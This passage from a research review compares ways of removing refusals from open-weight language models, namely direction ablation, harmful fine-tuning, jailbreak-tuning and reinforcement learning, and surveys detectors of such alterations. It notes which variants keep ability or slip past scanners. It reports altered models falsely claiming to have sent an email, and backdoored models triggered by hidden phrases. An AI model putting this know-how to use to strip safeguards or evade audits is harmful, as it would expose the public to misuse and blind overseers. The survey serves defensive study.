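Halloran concludes that jailbreak-tuning is ineffective at producing capable malicious assistants, but his evidence supports this only for the version he tested, which mixes a few harmful examples into harmless text. That mixing makes sense for someone trying to get the harmful examples past a provider's screening. Someone who has downloaded a model has no reason to hide them, which is why Hossain and colleagues used only harmful examples in their harmful attacks. Halloran's figures are therefore more relevant to attacks through fine-tuning services, where ablation isn't possible, than to the choice between ablation and fine-tuning for someone who has the weights.

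To compare the two attacks fairly, researchers would need to put equal effort into finding a good version of each, then compare the models' abilities at the same level of harmful compliance. None of these studies did that, and the GRP-Obliteration comparison described earlier was also uneven.

### When ablation damages ability

Removing a single direction should leave most of a model's abilities intact, but the result depends on the model and on how the attacker makes the edit. Young's *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) compared several programs for ablating models. The table shows scores on arithmetic word problems for the three models he tested before and after editing. One program automatically searches many versions of the edit, while the other two apply a single version.

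| Model | Original | After automatic search | After first single edit | After second single edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

The changes ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8 points in Yi. Yi's loss is far larger than chance would produce, and DeepSeek's 4.5-point loss may also be real, but the other differences are within the margin of error. Scores for academic knowledge and common sense never changed by more than 1.6 points, so testing only those abilities would have missed most of the damage to Yi.

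Arithmetic word problems are sensitive to small losses in accuracy because a mistake at any step can spoil the final answer. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it will solve about 77% of five-step problems. If an edit lowers its accuracy by 5 points per step, to 90%, it will solve only 59%, a drop of 18 points.

Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some of the same internal mechanisms. If so, removing refusal from Yi should always harm its arithmetic, but the other two programs left its score almost unchanged. The damage may have been avoidable, or those edits may have been weaker and left more refusals in place. The study reports refusal rates only for the program that searched automatically, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

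That program searches for edits that remove refusals while barely changing the first token of the model's replies to harmless requests. The size of this change was a poor guide to how much arithmetic ability a model lost, since a model can start its replies in the usual way and still make more mistakes later. The KL divergence for the first token was smallest in DeepSeek (0.043), which lost 4.5 points, and largest of the three in Mistral (0.317), which lost almost nothing.

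Young's November 2026 study found even larger losses in newer and bigger models. Correcting the edit for models that rescale their outputs (see the section on ablation) removed more refusals but sometimes severely damaged general ability. In Gemma-4-31B, the correction lowered the refusal rate by 20 percentage points compared with the uncorrected edit, but the corrected model's average score on five tests of knowledge, arithmetic, instruction following and programming was 21.4 points below the original model's. OLMo-2-32B's average score fell by 8.1 points, although the correction lowered its refusal rate by only 3 points more than the uncorrected edit did.

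These losses occurred even though Young limited how much the first token of harmless replies could change. Correcting for the rescaling makes the deletion more complete but may also remove more of what the model needs for other tasks. Young applied the correction to only one version of the edit, so other versions might behave differently.

Some people have removed nearly all refusals from new models with very little loss of ability. Young tested eight models that other people had edited. Four of them refused less often than the best model he had edited himself, and their average ability stayed within one point of the originals'.

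## Whether the answers are useful, true or malicious

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still be of little help to someone who wants to do harm. A harmful request can lead to a refusal, an empty or evasive reply, a reply that complies but is wrong, or valid harmful help, which answers the request with content that would work. An evasive reply might repeat the request or offer only generalities. The ablated Gemma model complied but was wrong when it described a bomb made from bath-bomb ingredients.

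The usual measures draw the line between success and failure in different places.

| Reply | Counts as a non-refusal | Looks harmful to a judge reading the text | Would help someone do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | No | No |
| Empty or evasive | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Compliant but wrong | Yes | Often | No |
| Valid harmful help | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Souly and colleagues, who introduced StrongREJECT in 2024, called an attack an "empty jailbreak" if it stops a model from refusing but gets nothing useful from it. StrongREJECT gives empty replies low scores but is less suited to catching wrong answers, because a specific and convincing reply can still be false.

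### Replies that neither refuse nor help

In Young's November 2026 study, about 17% or 30% of replies to harmful requests were neither refusals nor harmful, depending on which classifier judged harm. Across the 32 edited models in his main comparison, one classifier labeled 32.3% of replies as refusals. A second classifier judged 75.1% of the remaining replies harmful, which gives the 17% figure. The first classifier also labels harmfulness, and by its stricter standard only 55.8% of those replies were harmful, which gives the 30% figure. No human checked the labels, so the true share is uncertain.

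Few of these replies were gibberish, since at most 0.6% of any edited model's replies were empty, repetitive or unreadable. Ablation may not be why they were harmless. When the unedited models answered a harmful request, the second classifier judged 79.0% of their answers harmful, close to the figure for the edited models. The first classifier, however, judged 29.6% of answers harmful before editing and 55.8% after.

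A lower refusal rate doesn't guarantee more harmful answers. After the same kind of edit, Gemma-4-31B refused 40.4% of the requests and Gemma-2-27B refused 45.2%. But the second classifier found harmful content in only 31.6% of Gemma-4-31B's replies, compared with 45.5% of Gemma-2-27B's.

### Willingness without skill

David and Gervais (2026) tested in *Ablating Safety* whether removing refusals makes a model better at a task it sometimes declines. They gave three small Qwen models 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and 10 requests for misuse. Deleting the refusal direction from the activations raised the average security score from 0.46 to 0.50 out of 1. The rate of unsafe compliance with the misuse requests rose much more, from 0.10 to 0.47.

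The security score rose slightly, about as much as it would if the models had become more willing but no more skilled. Before the edit, they refused 17% of the security tasks. If a refusal scores zero, they averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted. After the edit they refused 11%, and the same average on the other 89% would give a score of 0.49. Deleting a random direction also lowered refusals of the security tasks to 11%, but it left unsafe compliance at 0.10.

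Training the models on similar security tasks raised the score to 0.87, so training can add something ablation can't. Some of that gain may come from learning the wording that the scoring rules checked for. When David and Gervais ran the models' code on four repair tasks, the trained models passed two and the originals passed one. The misuse results are also based on few replies, which were labelled safe or unsafe using a rule that checked for procedural language.

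Young cites two other studies that separate willingness from ability. In one, by Carleo and colleagues, ablated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but their size limited how often they succeeded. In the other, Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless topics, where researchers can check the answers safely, and then used jailbreaks to get answers. The jailbreaks reduced accuracy by as much as 92%.

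Halloran compared how well his ablated and jailbreak-tuned models could carry out harmful tasks. In one test, each of the six models he altered wrote jailbreak prompts against two target models, giving 12 comparisons. Ablation raised the success rate in all 12, while jailbreak-tuning lowered it in six. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B succeeded against one target for 64.6% of the goals before any change, 70.4% after ablation and 35.2% after jailbreak-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B was the only model for which jailbreak-tuning did better than ablation against both targets.

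Halloran also asked the models for help with cyberattacks. The ablated version scored higher than the jailbreak-tuned one for all six models, though sometimes only slightly, as with Qwen3-4B-Instruct (98.0% against 97.8%). The original Llama-3.1-8B already scored 98.1%, which left little room for improvement. The scores were also based on judgments of whether the replies would help, and nobody carried out the attacks. The results of both tests probably reflect how much his version of jailbreak-tuning damaged the models' general ability, so a less damaging version might have done better.

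### How often harmful answers are valid

The share of requests that receive valid harmful help is the product of two rates:

valid harmful help = compliance × validity given compliance

Kabir and Tiganj measured compliance and validity rates in the copies they had altered with each attack. For the fine-tuned Llama, compliance was 0.460 and validity was 0.671, so the share of valid harmful help was 0.460 × 0.671 = 0.309.

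| Model and version | Compliance | Validity given compliance | Valid harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.233 | 0.933 | 0.218 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 0.460 | 0.671 | 0.309 |
| Llama, ablation | 0.776 | 0.774 | 0.600 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.664 |
| Qwen, original | 0.236 | 0.840 | 0.198 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 0.673 | 0.802 | 0.540 |
| Qwen, ablation | 0.687 | 0.783 | 0.538 |
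| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.562 |

The fine-tuned Llama gave valid harmful help about half as often as the ablated one, mostly because it complied less often. Matching the ablated copy's compliance rate would have raised its rate of valid harmful help from 0.309 to 0.521, while matching the ablated copy's validity would have raised it only to 0.356.

This low compliance is surprising because the same copy scored close to 5 out of 5 for harmfulness in the earlier tests. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The earlier tests used different requests and scoring, and a model that can no longer write working programs or follow instructions may fail requests that depend on those abilities.

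In Qwen, the three attacks produced almost the same amount of valid harmful help, because reinforcement learning led to the most compliance but the lowest share of valid answers. The fine-tuned Qwen had lost much of its ability to follow instructions, yet its harmful answers were valid slightly more often than those of the other two copies. General ability tests therefore don't reliably predict how useful a model's harmful answers will be.

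The original models have the highest validity in both families, but they answered fewer than a quarter of the requests, and those may have been easier to answer correctly. The difference in validity therefore doesn't prove that the attacks damaged the models' knowledge. Suppose the ablated Llama still gave the same answers to the requests that the original had answered. The additional compliance would be 0.776 − 0.233 = 0.543 and the additional valid help 0.600 − 0.218 = 0.382, so about 70% of the additional answers would be valid. Harder requests could account for that lower rate without any loss of knowledge.

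"Valid" here means a reply passed a benchmark's scoring procedure. Nobody followed the instructions in the replies to see whether they worked, so the figures are better suited to comparing the attacks than to estimating real-world danger.

### Effects on truthfulness

An altered model may also become less truthful about harmless subjects. Halloran ran two tests for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements. In the first, the models summarized 150 long dialogues, and he counted the summaries that contradicted or went beyond the source. Jailbreak-tuning raised the average rate of faulty summaries across the six models by 41.2 percentage points, while ablation lowered it by 1.7 points. Jailbreak-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 54.7% to 96.7%.

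The book passages in Halloran's training data may explain much of this increase, because a model trained to continue stories might well add invented details to a summary. Harmful fine-tuning on other data could have a smaller effect.

The second test, TruthfulQA, uses questions likely to elicit common falsehoods. The gap between the attacks was much narrower than on the first test. Jailbreak-tuning raised the rate of false answers by an average of 8.9 percentage points, and ablation raised it by 3.6. In two of the reasoning models, ablation raised the rate nearly as much as jailbreak-tuning did. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave false answers 58.7% of the time before either attack, 64.9% after ablation and 65.6% after jailbreak-tuning.

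Kabir and Tiganj's TruthfulQA results also suggest that ablation reduces accuracy only slightly. It lowered Qwen's score from 62.9% to 60.2% and Llama's from 55.0% to 50.8%. Fine-tuning lowered them to 45.9% and 41.4%. Reinforcement learning lowered Qwen's score by 2.9 points, about as much as ablation did, but it lowered Llama's by 10.

Deleting a refusal direction can let a model give accurate answers, but this depends on what else the direction encodes. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, deleted the direction behind political censorship, including refusals to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, in several models. Most of them then answered correctly. In one Qwen model, however, the censorship direction was entangled with factual knowledge, and deleting it made the model describe the wrong events. Deleting that model's safety direction did not have this effect.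 An uncensored answer may also remain biased. Young cites a study by Ko in which ablation did not remove a bias about Taiwan that depended on the script the text was written in.

### Accepting the impossible

Some altered models also stopped admitting what they didn't know or couldn't do. Kabir and Tiganj asked their copies about things that do not exist and counted how often the copies accepted the premise and made up information. The last column shows results for the copies that were trained by reinforcement learning and then trained further to correct this problem.

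| Model | Original | Fine-tuning | Ablation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, then correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.160 | 0.983 | 0.125 | 0.970 | 0.020 |
| Qwen | 0.608 | 0.968 | 0.755 | 0.988 | 0.788 |

Both kinds of compliance training made the models accept almost every false premise. Ablation left Llama's acceptance rate about the same but somewhat increased that of Qwen, which already accepted most false premises.

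The reward in harmful reinforcement learning may explain this. Answers scored high if they went along with a request and low if they declined. All the requests were harmful, so the training contained no examples where "I can't do that" was the honest answer. A model can get the same reward whether it learns not to refuse harmful requests or not to decline anything. Harmful fine-tuning has a similar gap, because every example pairs a request with an answer that accepts it.

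Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal share a core, which may also contribute. Compliance training may weaken this core, and admissions of inability with it. Ablating a safety direction left many of the other refusals in place, which fits the result for the ablated Llama.

The same tendency appeared when users asked for actions the models couldn't perform. In one example, a user asked Qwen, which had no access to an email program, to send an email. The original model replied that it couldn't. The copy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the message without mentioning that it couldn't send it, while the fine-tuned and ablated copies both claimed to have sent it. Ablation can therefore also produce such false claims, although a single example can't show how often.

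To correct the problem, Kabir and Tiganj briefly trained the reinforcement-learning copies further, rewarding them for recognizing missing tools, impossible actions, false premises and questions too vague to answer. False acceptance fell from 0.970 to 0.020 in Llama, well below the original model's rate, and from 0.988 to 0.788 in Qwen, still above the original model's rate.

Harmful compliance fell only slightly, from 0.807 to 0.756 in Llama and from 0.744 to 0.736 in Qwen, and valid harmful help fell by a similar amount. Training can therefore teach a model to state its limits without teaching it to refuse harmful requests again, and an attacker could use such training to make a harmful model more dependable.

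Llama's very low rate after the correction isn't entirely reassuring, because the test counts only false acceptances. A model that answered every question with "I don't know of that" would score zero. Questions about obscure things that do exist would show whether the correction made Llama more accurate or only more likely to give that response.

### Whether compliance turns into malice

A model can comply with harmful requests without being malicious. A malicious model might deceive or harm a user who had asked for nothing harmful. Researchers have studied this mostly as emergent misalignment. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) defines the term as a model starting to give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects after being trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior.

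Betley and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, in models trained to write insecure code. These models were more likely than models trained to accept harmful requests to give malicious answers to ordinary questions, but much less likely to comply with harmful requests. The misalignment did not appear when users in the training conversations asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. So the effect seems to depend on whether the training data show a model working against its user or doing what the user asks.

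A later experiment with GPT-4o supports this distinction. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a "helpful-only" version that had no safety training and was rewarded for answering every query. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and showed no general misalignment. After training on incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as safety-trained models given the same training.

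In this experiment, being willing to answer everything did not make a model generally malicious, and safety training did not prevent general malice. But the helpful-only model never had refusals to remove, so it is an imperfect substitute for an attacked model. The helpful-only model's narrow failures also show that indiscriminate compliance can endanger the user.

Later research disagrees about what spreads in emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a trained model's answers tended to be more malicious the closer the test question was to the training data in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona and that no general misalignment direction works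 across differently trained models.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) argues for a misalignment persona, using Qwen2.5 models. In a model trained on bad medical advice, deleting a direction that the study identifies with the persona reduced broad misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while deleting random directions left it at about 22%. Since about half of the misalignment remained, the persona direction can't be the whole mechanism. Deleting a direction taken from a model trained on different data did not remove the misalignment, which agrees with Li and colleagues that such directions don't transfer easily.

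If Li and colleagues' finding also applies to harmful fine-tuning, the fine-tuning should most strongly affect requests that resemble the training data. This would explain why compliance spreads easily from one kind of harmful request to another without necessarily making a model hostile in ordinary conversation. The result could therefore depend on the training examples, and answers that deceive or insult the user might teach the model to do the same, as well as to comply.

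There is less reason to expect malice from ablation, because it doesn't train the model on any bad behavior. But it can still affect decisions unrelated to refusal. Young cites a study by Fafuła in which ablated models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had not led to any refusals. This is a reason to test an ablated model's behavior instead of assuming that only its refusals have changed.

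### Ethics and personality scores

Kabir and Tiganj gave their copies several tests of moral and social judgment. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

| Model and test | Original | Reinforcement learning | Ablation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, everyday moral judgments | 72.3 | 72.7 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen, matching character traits to behavior | 92.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 80.1 |
| Qwen, recognizing toxic statements | 83.4 | 82.9 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
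| Qwen, avoiding social stereotypes | 77.2 | 75.9 | 79.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama, everyday moral judgments | 70.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 | 52.2 |
| Llama, matching character traits to behavior | 87.0 | 70.2 | 87.4 | 35.2 |
| Llama, recognizing toxic statements | 84.9 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama, avoiding social stereotypes | 64.1 | 49.1 | 62.1 | 38.0 |

Fine-tuning had the largest effect in every row, but low scores don't show that a model has acquired bad values. The fine-tuned copies had lost a good deal of general ability, and a model that chooses answers almost at random will do badly on any test. The fine-tuned Llama scored 38.0% on stereotypes, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three options.

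Both original models scored about 50% on two other parts of the ethics test, justice and duties, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. The fine-tuned Qwen scored 55.5% on justice, the highest of any version, but harmful training is unlikely to have made it more just.

The other attacks did less damage to general ability, so their results are easier to interpret. Ablation lowered Qwen's score for recognizing toxic statements by 15 points but Llama's by only 2. This matches the earlier finding that ablation weakened Qwen's judgments of harmful requests more than Llama's. Reinforcement learning had almost no effect on Qwen's scores but lowered Llama's by 9 to 17 points on all four tests in the table. Llama kept its arithmetic and programming ability after the same training, so a general loss of ability is a less convincing explanation for these drops.

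Kabir and Tiganj also gave the models personality questionnaires, including one on the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Fine-tuning again caused the largest changes in both families. Reinforcement learning changed Qwen's dark-triad answers more than its answers to the ordinary personality questions, which stayed close to the original's. It also shifted Llama's dark-triad answers. The ablated Llama stayed closer to the original on the ordinary questions.

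A change in these scores may not mean a change in how a model treats people. Kabir and Tiganj use the questionnaires to describe how a model answers standard questions, and do not claim that it has a personality. Damage to the model could also shift the scores. Random answers on a scale from 1 to 5 average 3, so a model that originally disagreed with statements that endorse manipulating people would appear more manipulative if it began answering at random.

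One reply from the fine-tuned Llama looks more like emergent misalignment. Asked to rate how likely it was to refuse harmful requests, the model gave no rating and introduced unrelated harmful principles. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning can affect more than a model's answers to harmful requests, though a single reply from a badly damaged model is weak evidence.

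## How each kind of alteration can be detected

The side effects described in the last three sections are also evidence that a model has been altered. Someone who receives a model of uncertain origin can look for such evidence in its replies, activations or weights. Each requires a different level of access, and the attacks leave different traces in each.

### Behavior

Testing behavior requires only the ability to send requests, so it is the only method available to people who use a model through another company's app. The tester sends harmful requests and counts how many the model refuses. Every attack in this report lowers that number, but a low number doesn't prove that anyone altered the model. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, sent 20 harmful requests to each of 14 models. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an unmodified chat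 model, complied 95% of the time, more often than a deliberately uncensored Llama model (82%). The tester therefore needs to know how often the original model refuses.

Other behavior can suggest which attack someone used. Poor arithmetic or instruction following points to harmful fine-tuning, and inventing facts about things that don't exist points to compliance training of either kind. A model that correctly classifies a request as harmful and then complies is more likely to have undergone reinforcement learning or ablation. None of these signs is dependable, because a careful attacker can avoid much of the damage. Kabir and Tiganj warn against relying on fabrication or self-judgment as safety signals, since further training can change them without restoring refusals.

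Behavioral tests can also miss an altered model completely. Some attacks train a model to comply only when a request contains a particular phrase or format, known as a trigger, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger may see only normal refusals. Jailbreak-tuning can work similarly, since the attacker uses the same jailbreak in training and afterwards. Messenger points out that someone could also train a model to refuse the requests in well-known tests while complying with others.

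### Activations

Messenger developed a scanner that looks for the difference between harmful and harmless requests inside the model. It uses 16 pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It finds a direction from the difference in average activations, as ablation does, and measures how far each request's activation lies along it. The separation score is

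separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / s

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless requests along the direction, and s is the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 8 and 0 and the spread is 2, the score is 4. The scanner computes the score at a range of layers and keeps the highest. It treats a score above 3.5 as normal and one below 2 as a sign that safety training is missing.

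The table shows some of the results. Compliance is the share of the 20 harmful requests that a model complied with. Messenger estimated it by searching for stock refusal phrases.

| Model | Separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat model | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ablated | 3.33 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored fine-tune (DarkIdol) | 5.45 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored fine-tune (Dolphin) | 1.38 | 82% |
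| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | 0.69 | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat model | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ablated | 4.54 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, chat model | 1.39 | 95% |

Messenger sorts the altered models into four classes by what happened to the separation and its direction. In the base models and two Dolphin fine-tunes, harmful and harmless requests were barely separated. Dolphin's makers had removed refusals from their training data, and Messenger suggests that these models never learned to separate the two kinds of request, unlike a chat model whose separation an attacker has destroyed.

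Ablating Llama reduced the separation and rotated its direction. At one layer, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the original. The score did not fall to zero because the scanner calculates a new direction for each model, so it detects any difference between harmful and harmless requests that remains after the edit. The separate harmfulness signal described earlier may be part of that difference.

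In the third class, ablation rotates the direction but leaves the separation almost unchanged. The only example is the ablated Gemma. Its maker had found that the usual weight edit worked poorly on Gemma 2 because of the rescaling described earlier, and used a different procedure. The model's compliance rate rose from 5% to 100%, while its score fell by only 0.12.

To catch such cases, Messenger added a second check that compares a model with a trusted copy of the original. A model fails if the cosine similarity between their directions is below 0.8 or if the separation has changed by more than 20%. The ablated Llama failed on both measures, with a similarity of 0.55 and a change of 41%. Messenger also counts the ablated Gemma as a failure, but on weaker evidence. At the layer where the original's separation was greatest, the similarity was 0.83 and the change about 15%, which would pass.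 The similarity fell as low as 0.70 at other layers, but checking more layers creates more chances for a false alarm. None of the 14 models was a harmless fine-tune of a chat model, so the study didn't measure how often such models would trigger false alarms.

DarkIdol is the only example of the fourth class, in which the separation and its direction both survive. It complied 97% of the time, yet its score stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger tried. Its maker has not documented the training, which may have mainly affected the last layers or the choice of opening words. Two attacks described earlier had similar effects. Training on an obedient persona left harmful and harmless requests almost as separate as before, and Kabir and Tiganj found that harmful reinforcement learning preserved much of the separation. Messenger's scanner might therefore miss models altered by either attack, although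 the study did not test any model known to come from them.

To estimate the scanner's accuracy, Messenger set the thresholds using 13 models, classified the remaining one as having normal, weakened or missing safety training, and repeated this for each model. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 models correctly, or 71%. Two of the errors were serious, because the ablated Gemma and DarkIdol passed as normal. The other two were partly due to the labels. The scanner classified Mistral and the ablated Llama as missing safety training, which fits their behavior better than Messenger's labels.

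The scores are imprecise. Messenger estimated how much they would vary with different request pairs, and the typical 95% interval was 3.4 points wide, almost as large as the passing score. The scores also tend to be too high, because the scanner chooses the direction and measures the separation on the same requests. The scores correlated with compliance at −0.55, but the rank correlation was weaker and could be due to chance.

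Comparing an altered model's activations with the original's can reveal what the model was trained on, as well as whether its refusals are intact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. The researchers ran each model and its original on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they amplified this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data. An AI agent with access to this evidence identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

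This method might reveal harmful fine-tuning but not ablation, which involves no training data to recover. The trace that fine-tuning leaves seems to depend on the examples sharing a subject, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removed it. It could be faint in models like Halloran's jailbreak-tuned ones, whose training data were mostly book passages.

Harmful reinforcement learning may change a model's activations in similar ways across categories of harm. When Kabir and Tiganj trained copies of a model on different categories, the copies' activations resembled one another more than they resembled the original's. A detector built from a few such models might recognize others, but nobody has tested this.

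### Weights

Someone who has both the altered model and the original can subtract one set of weights from the other. Ablating a single direction leaves a distinctive difference, because it changes each matrix by

ΔW = −r rᵀW

Every column of ΔW is a multiple of r, so the change has rank one. In the toy model, the edit adds −7r to the column (5, 2, 5) and r to the column (1, 1, −2).

Singular values show whether a real change has this form. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces that are perpendicular to one another, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the sizes of those pieces, from largest to smallest. The share of the change's energy in the largest piece is

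E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

A rank-one change has only one nonzero singular value, so E₁ is 1.0. A change with singular values of 3, 2 and 1 has an E₁ of 9 / (9 + 4 + 1) = 9/14, or about 0.64. If an attacker deletes two directions and the resulting change has two equal nonzero singular values, E₁ is 0.5.

A high E₁ doesn't prove ablation, because small harmless fine-tunes can produce one too. In the simplest form of training, each token in the data changes a matrix by a rank-one amount. When the examples are similar, many of these changes point in nearly the same direction and add up to one dominant component. LoRA makes fine-tuning look even more like ablation by limiting the number of directions the change can have. A LoRA add-on restricted to one direction per matrix always has an E₁ of 1.0, whether it teaches a model to comply with harmful requests or to write recipes.

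The measure also doesn't distinguish removing refusals from adding them. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026), safety training made an ablated model refuse every harmful request in a test, but E₁ was still 1.0. E₁ was also 1.0 after Hurtado deleted a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, even though the edited model kept refusing.

Examining the directions in the weight difference can reveal more about what training added. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) measured how closely a model's activations aligned with the directions that had the largest singular values as the model ran. Their monitor recorded the normal range for each direction during ordinary conversations and flagged anything outside it. They tested it on models with backdoors, which complied with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. In eight of nine setups, it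 flagged between 93% and 100% of the replies to requests containing the trigger, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations.

This approach is better suited than ordinary behavioral tests to attacks like jailbreak-tuning, because the monitor doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. But it can only detect the attack once a user sends the trigger, so it helps a company that runs the model more than a site that only stores it. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried using the altered model's weights without subtracting the original's. This detected every attack on some models but did little better than chance on others.

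A LoRA add-on published as a separate file is easier to inspect, because the file contains the weight change. In *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), a detector perfectly separated harmless add-ons from ones with backdoors for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, without running the models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation on one small Qwen model, using only simple measures of the size of the change. These results show that a hosting site could scan add-ons with little computation, but both papers tested backdoors. A dataset of openly harmful examples may leave a different pattern, so the results don't establish that a scan could recognize harmful fine-tuning.

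### Combining activations and weights

Hurtado combined two signals so that each could cover for the other's weaknesses. One is E₁, averaged over matrices in the middle layers. The other measures how much of the gap between harmful and harmless requests remains along the original model's refusal direction:

ρ = gap in the altered model / gap in the original

In the toy model, the harmful average has a component of 4 along r and the harmless average has −1, so the gap is 5. Ablation sets both components to zero, which gives ρ = 0/5 = 0. An unaltered model has a ρ of 1. Unlike Messenger's first check, this ratio always uses the original model's direction, so a difference that remains along another direction can't hide the loss.

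The ratio can miss models from which an attacker has deleted several directions, since one direction captures only part of that edit. It can also miss altered reasoning models, because whether they refuse may be determined during their written reasoning, after the point where Hurtado measures the gap. In both cases E₁ usually remained high. Hurtado combined the signals by measuring how many standard deviations each lay from its average, then adding the results so that a low ρ and a high E₁ both raised the score.

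The test set contained 57 altered models and 37 harmless ones, including fine-tunes and blends of several models. The table compares the combined audit with its two parts and with Messenger's second check. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered model is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the other columns, Hurtado set the threshold without using one family of models and then tested it on that family. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered models caught and the share of harmless models cleared.

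| Method | AUROC | Altered models caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined audit | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Activation gap alone | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Weight energy alone | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Messenger's second check | 0.66 | 42% | 20% | 0.61 |

Messenger's method did much worse here than the original study's 71% might suggest, though the two figures measure different things. The larger set of models, which included harmless edits, was a harder test. Hurtado's figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the set left out 14 models that still refused harmful requests and contained no harmless models with strengthened safety training, which E₁ would probably flag. Because the set had only 37 harmless models, the combined audit's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

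Even a false-alarm rate of 11% would be a problem for a large hosting site. The count by 10a Labs suggests that about half a percent of the models on Hugging Face are altered. At that rate, 50 of every 10,000 models would be altered. The audit would catch 45 of them and raise about 1,095 false alarms, so only about one flag in 25 would be correct. More of the flags would be correct if the site scanned only models derived from chat models, where alterations are more common. Hurtado recommends that a flag lead to human review instead of automatic removal.

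The evidence also has a gap for compressed copies. They make up most of the altered repositories that 10a Labs found, but Hurtado's harmless set contained none. Compression changes every weight slightly, which could blur the pattern that E₁ measures. It may affect activations less, since compressing one Llama model changed Messenger's separation scores by no more than 4.4%.

The audit also needs a trusted copy of the original model. Using the wrong reference model by mistake may not matter much. When Hurtado compared an ablated Qwen3 chat model with the base model instead of the original chat model, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the edit. But a site can't rely on the uploader to identify the original, because comparing one altered model with another could hide the change. Hurtado suggests that publishers digitally sign their models so that a site can verify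 the reference copy. Even with a genuine original, a determined owner can train an altered model to pass the audit.

### What a fine-tuning provider can see

A company that sells fine-tuning is better placed to detect alterations than a hosting site. It supplied the original model, so it has a trusted reference to compare against. It also receives the training data and can examine the altered model before the customer uses it. A hosting site receives only the finished weights and any description the uploader provides.

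Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested how much this access helps. They gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked it to rate the risk of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. The test covered eight attacks and five harmless jobs on OpenAI models, with 20 audits of each. The attacks were hard to spot because a filter that checked training examples one by one would pass them. They included Qi and colleagues' obedient persona, datasets with harmful content in code, and a dataset with only 1% harmful examples.

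The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent got right with different kinds of access.

| What the agent could use | Detected with 1% false alarms | Detected with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0% |
| A standard harmfulness test | 19.4% | 0.6% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| Training data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% | 1.9% |
| Training data, questions and an adaptable test | 47.7% | 45.3% |
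| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset | 56.2% | 6.2% |

The training data helped most when the agent could use it to design a better behavioral test. For example, the agent could work out the code used in a few training examples, send both models a harmful request written in it, and find that only the fine-tuned one answered. Someone without the data would not know to test the models with that code.

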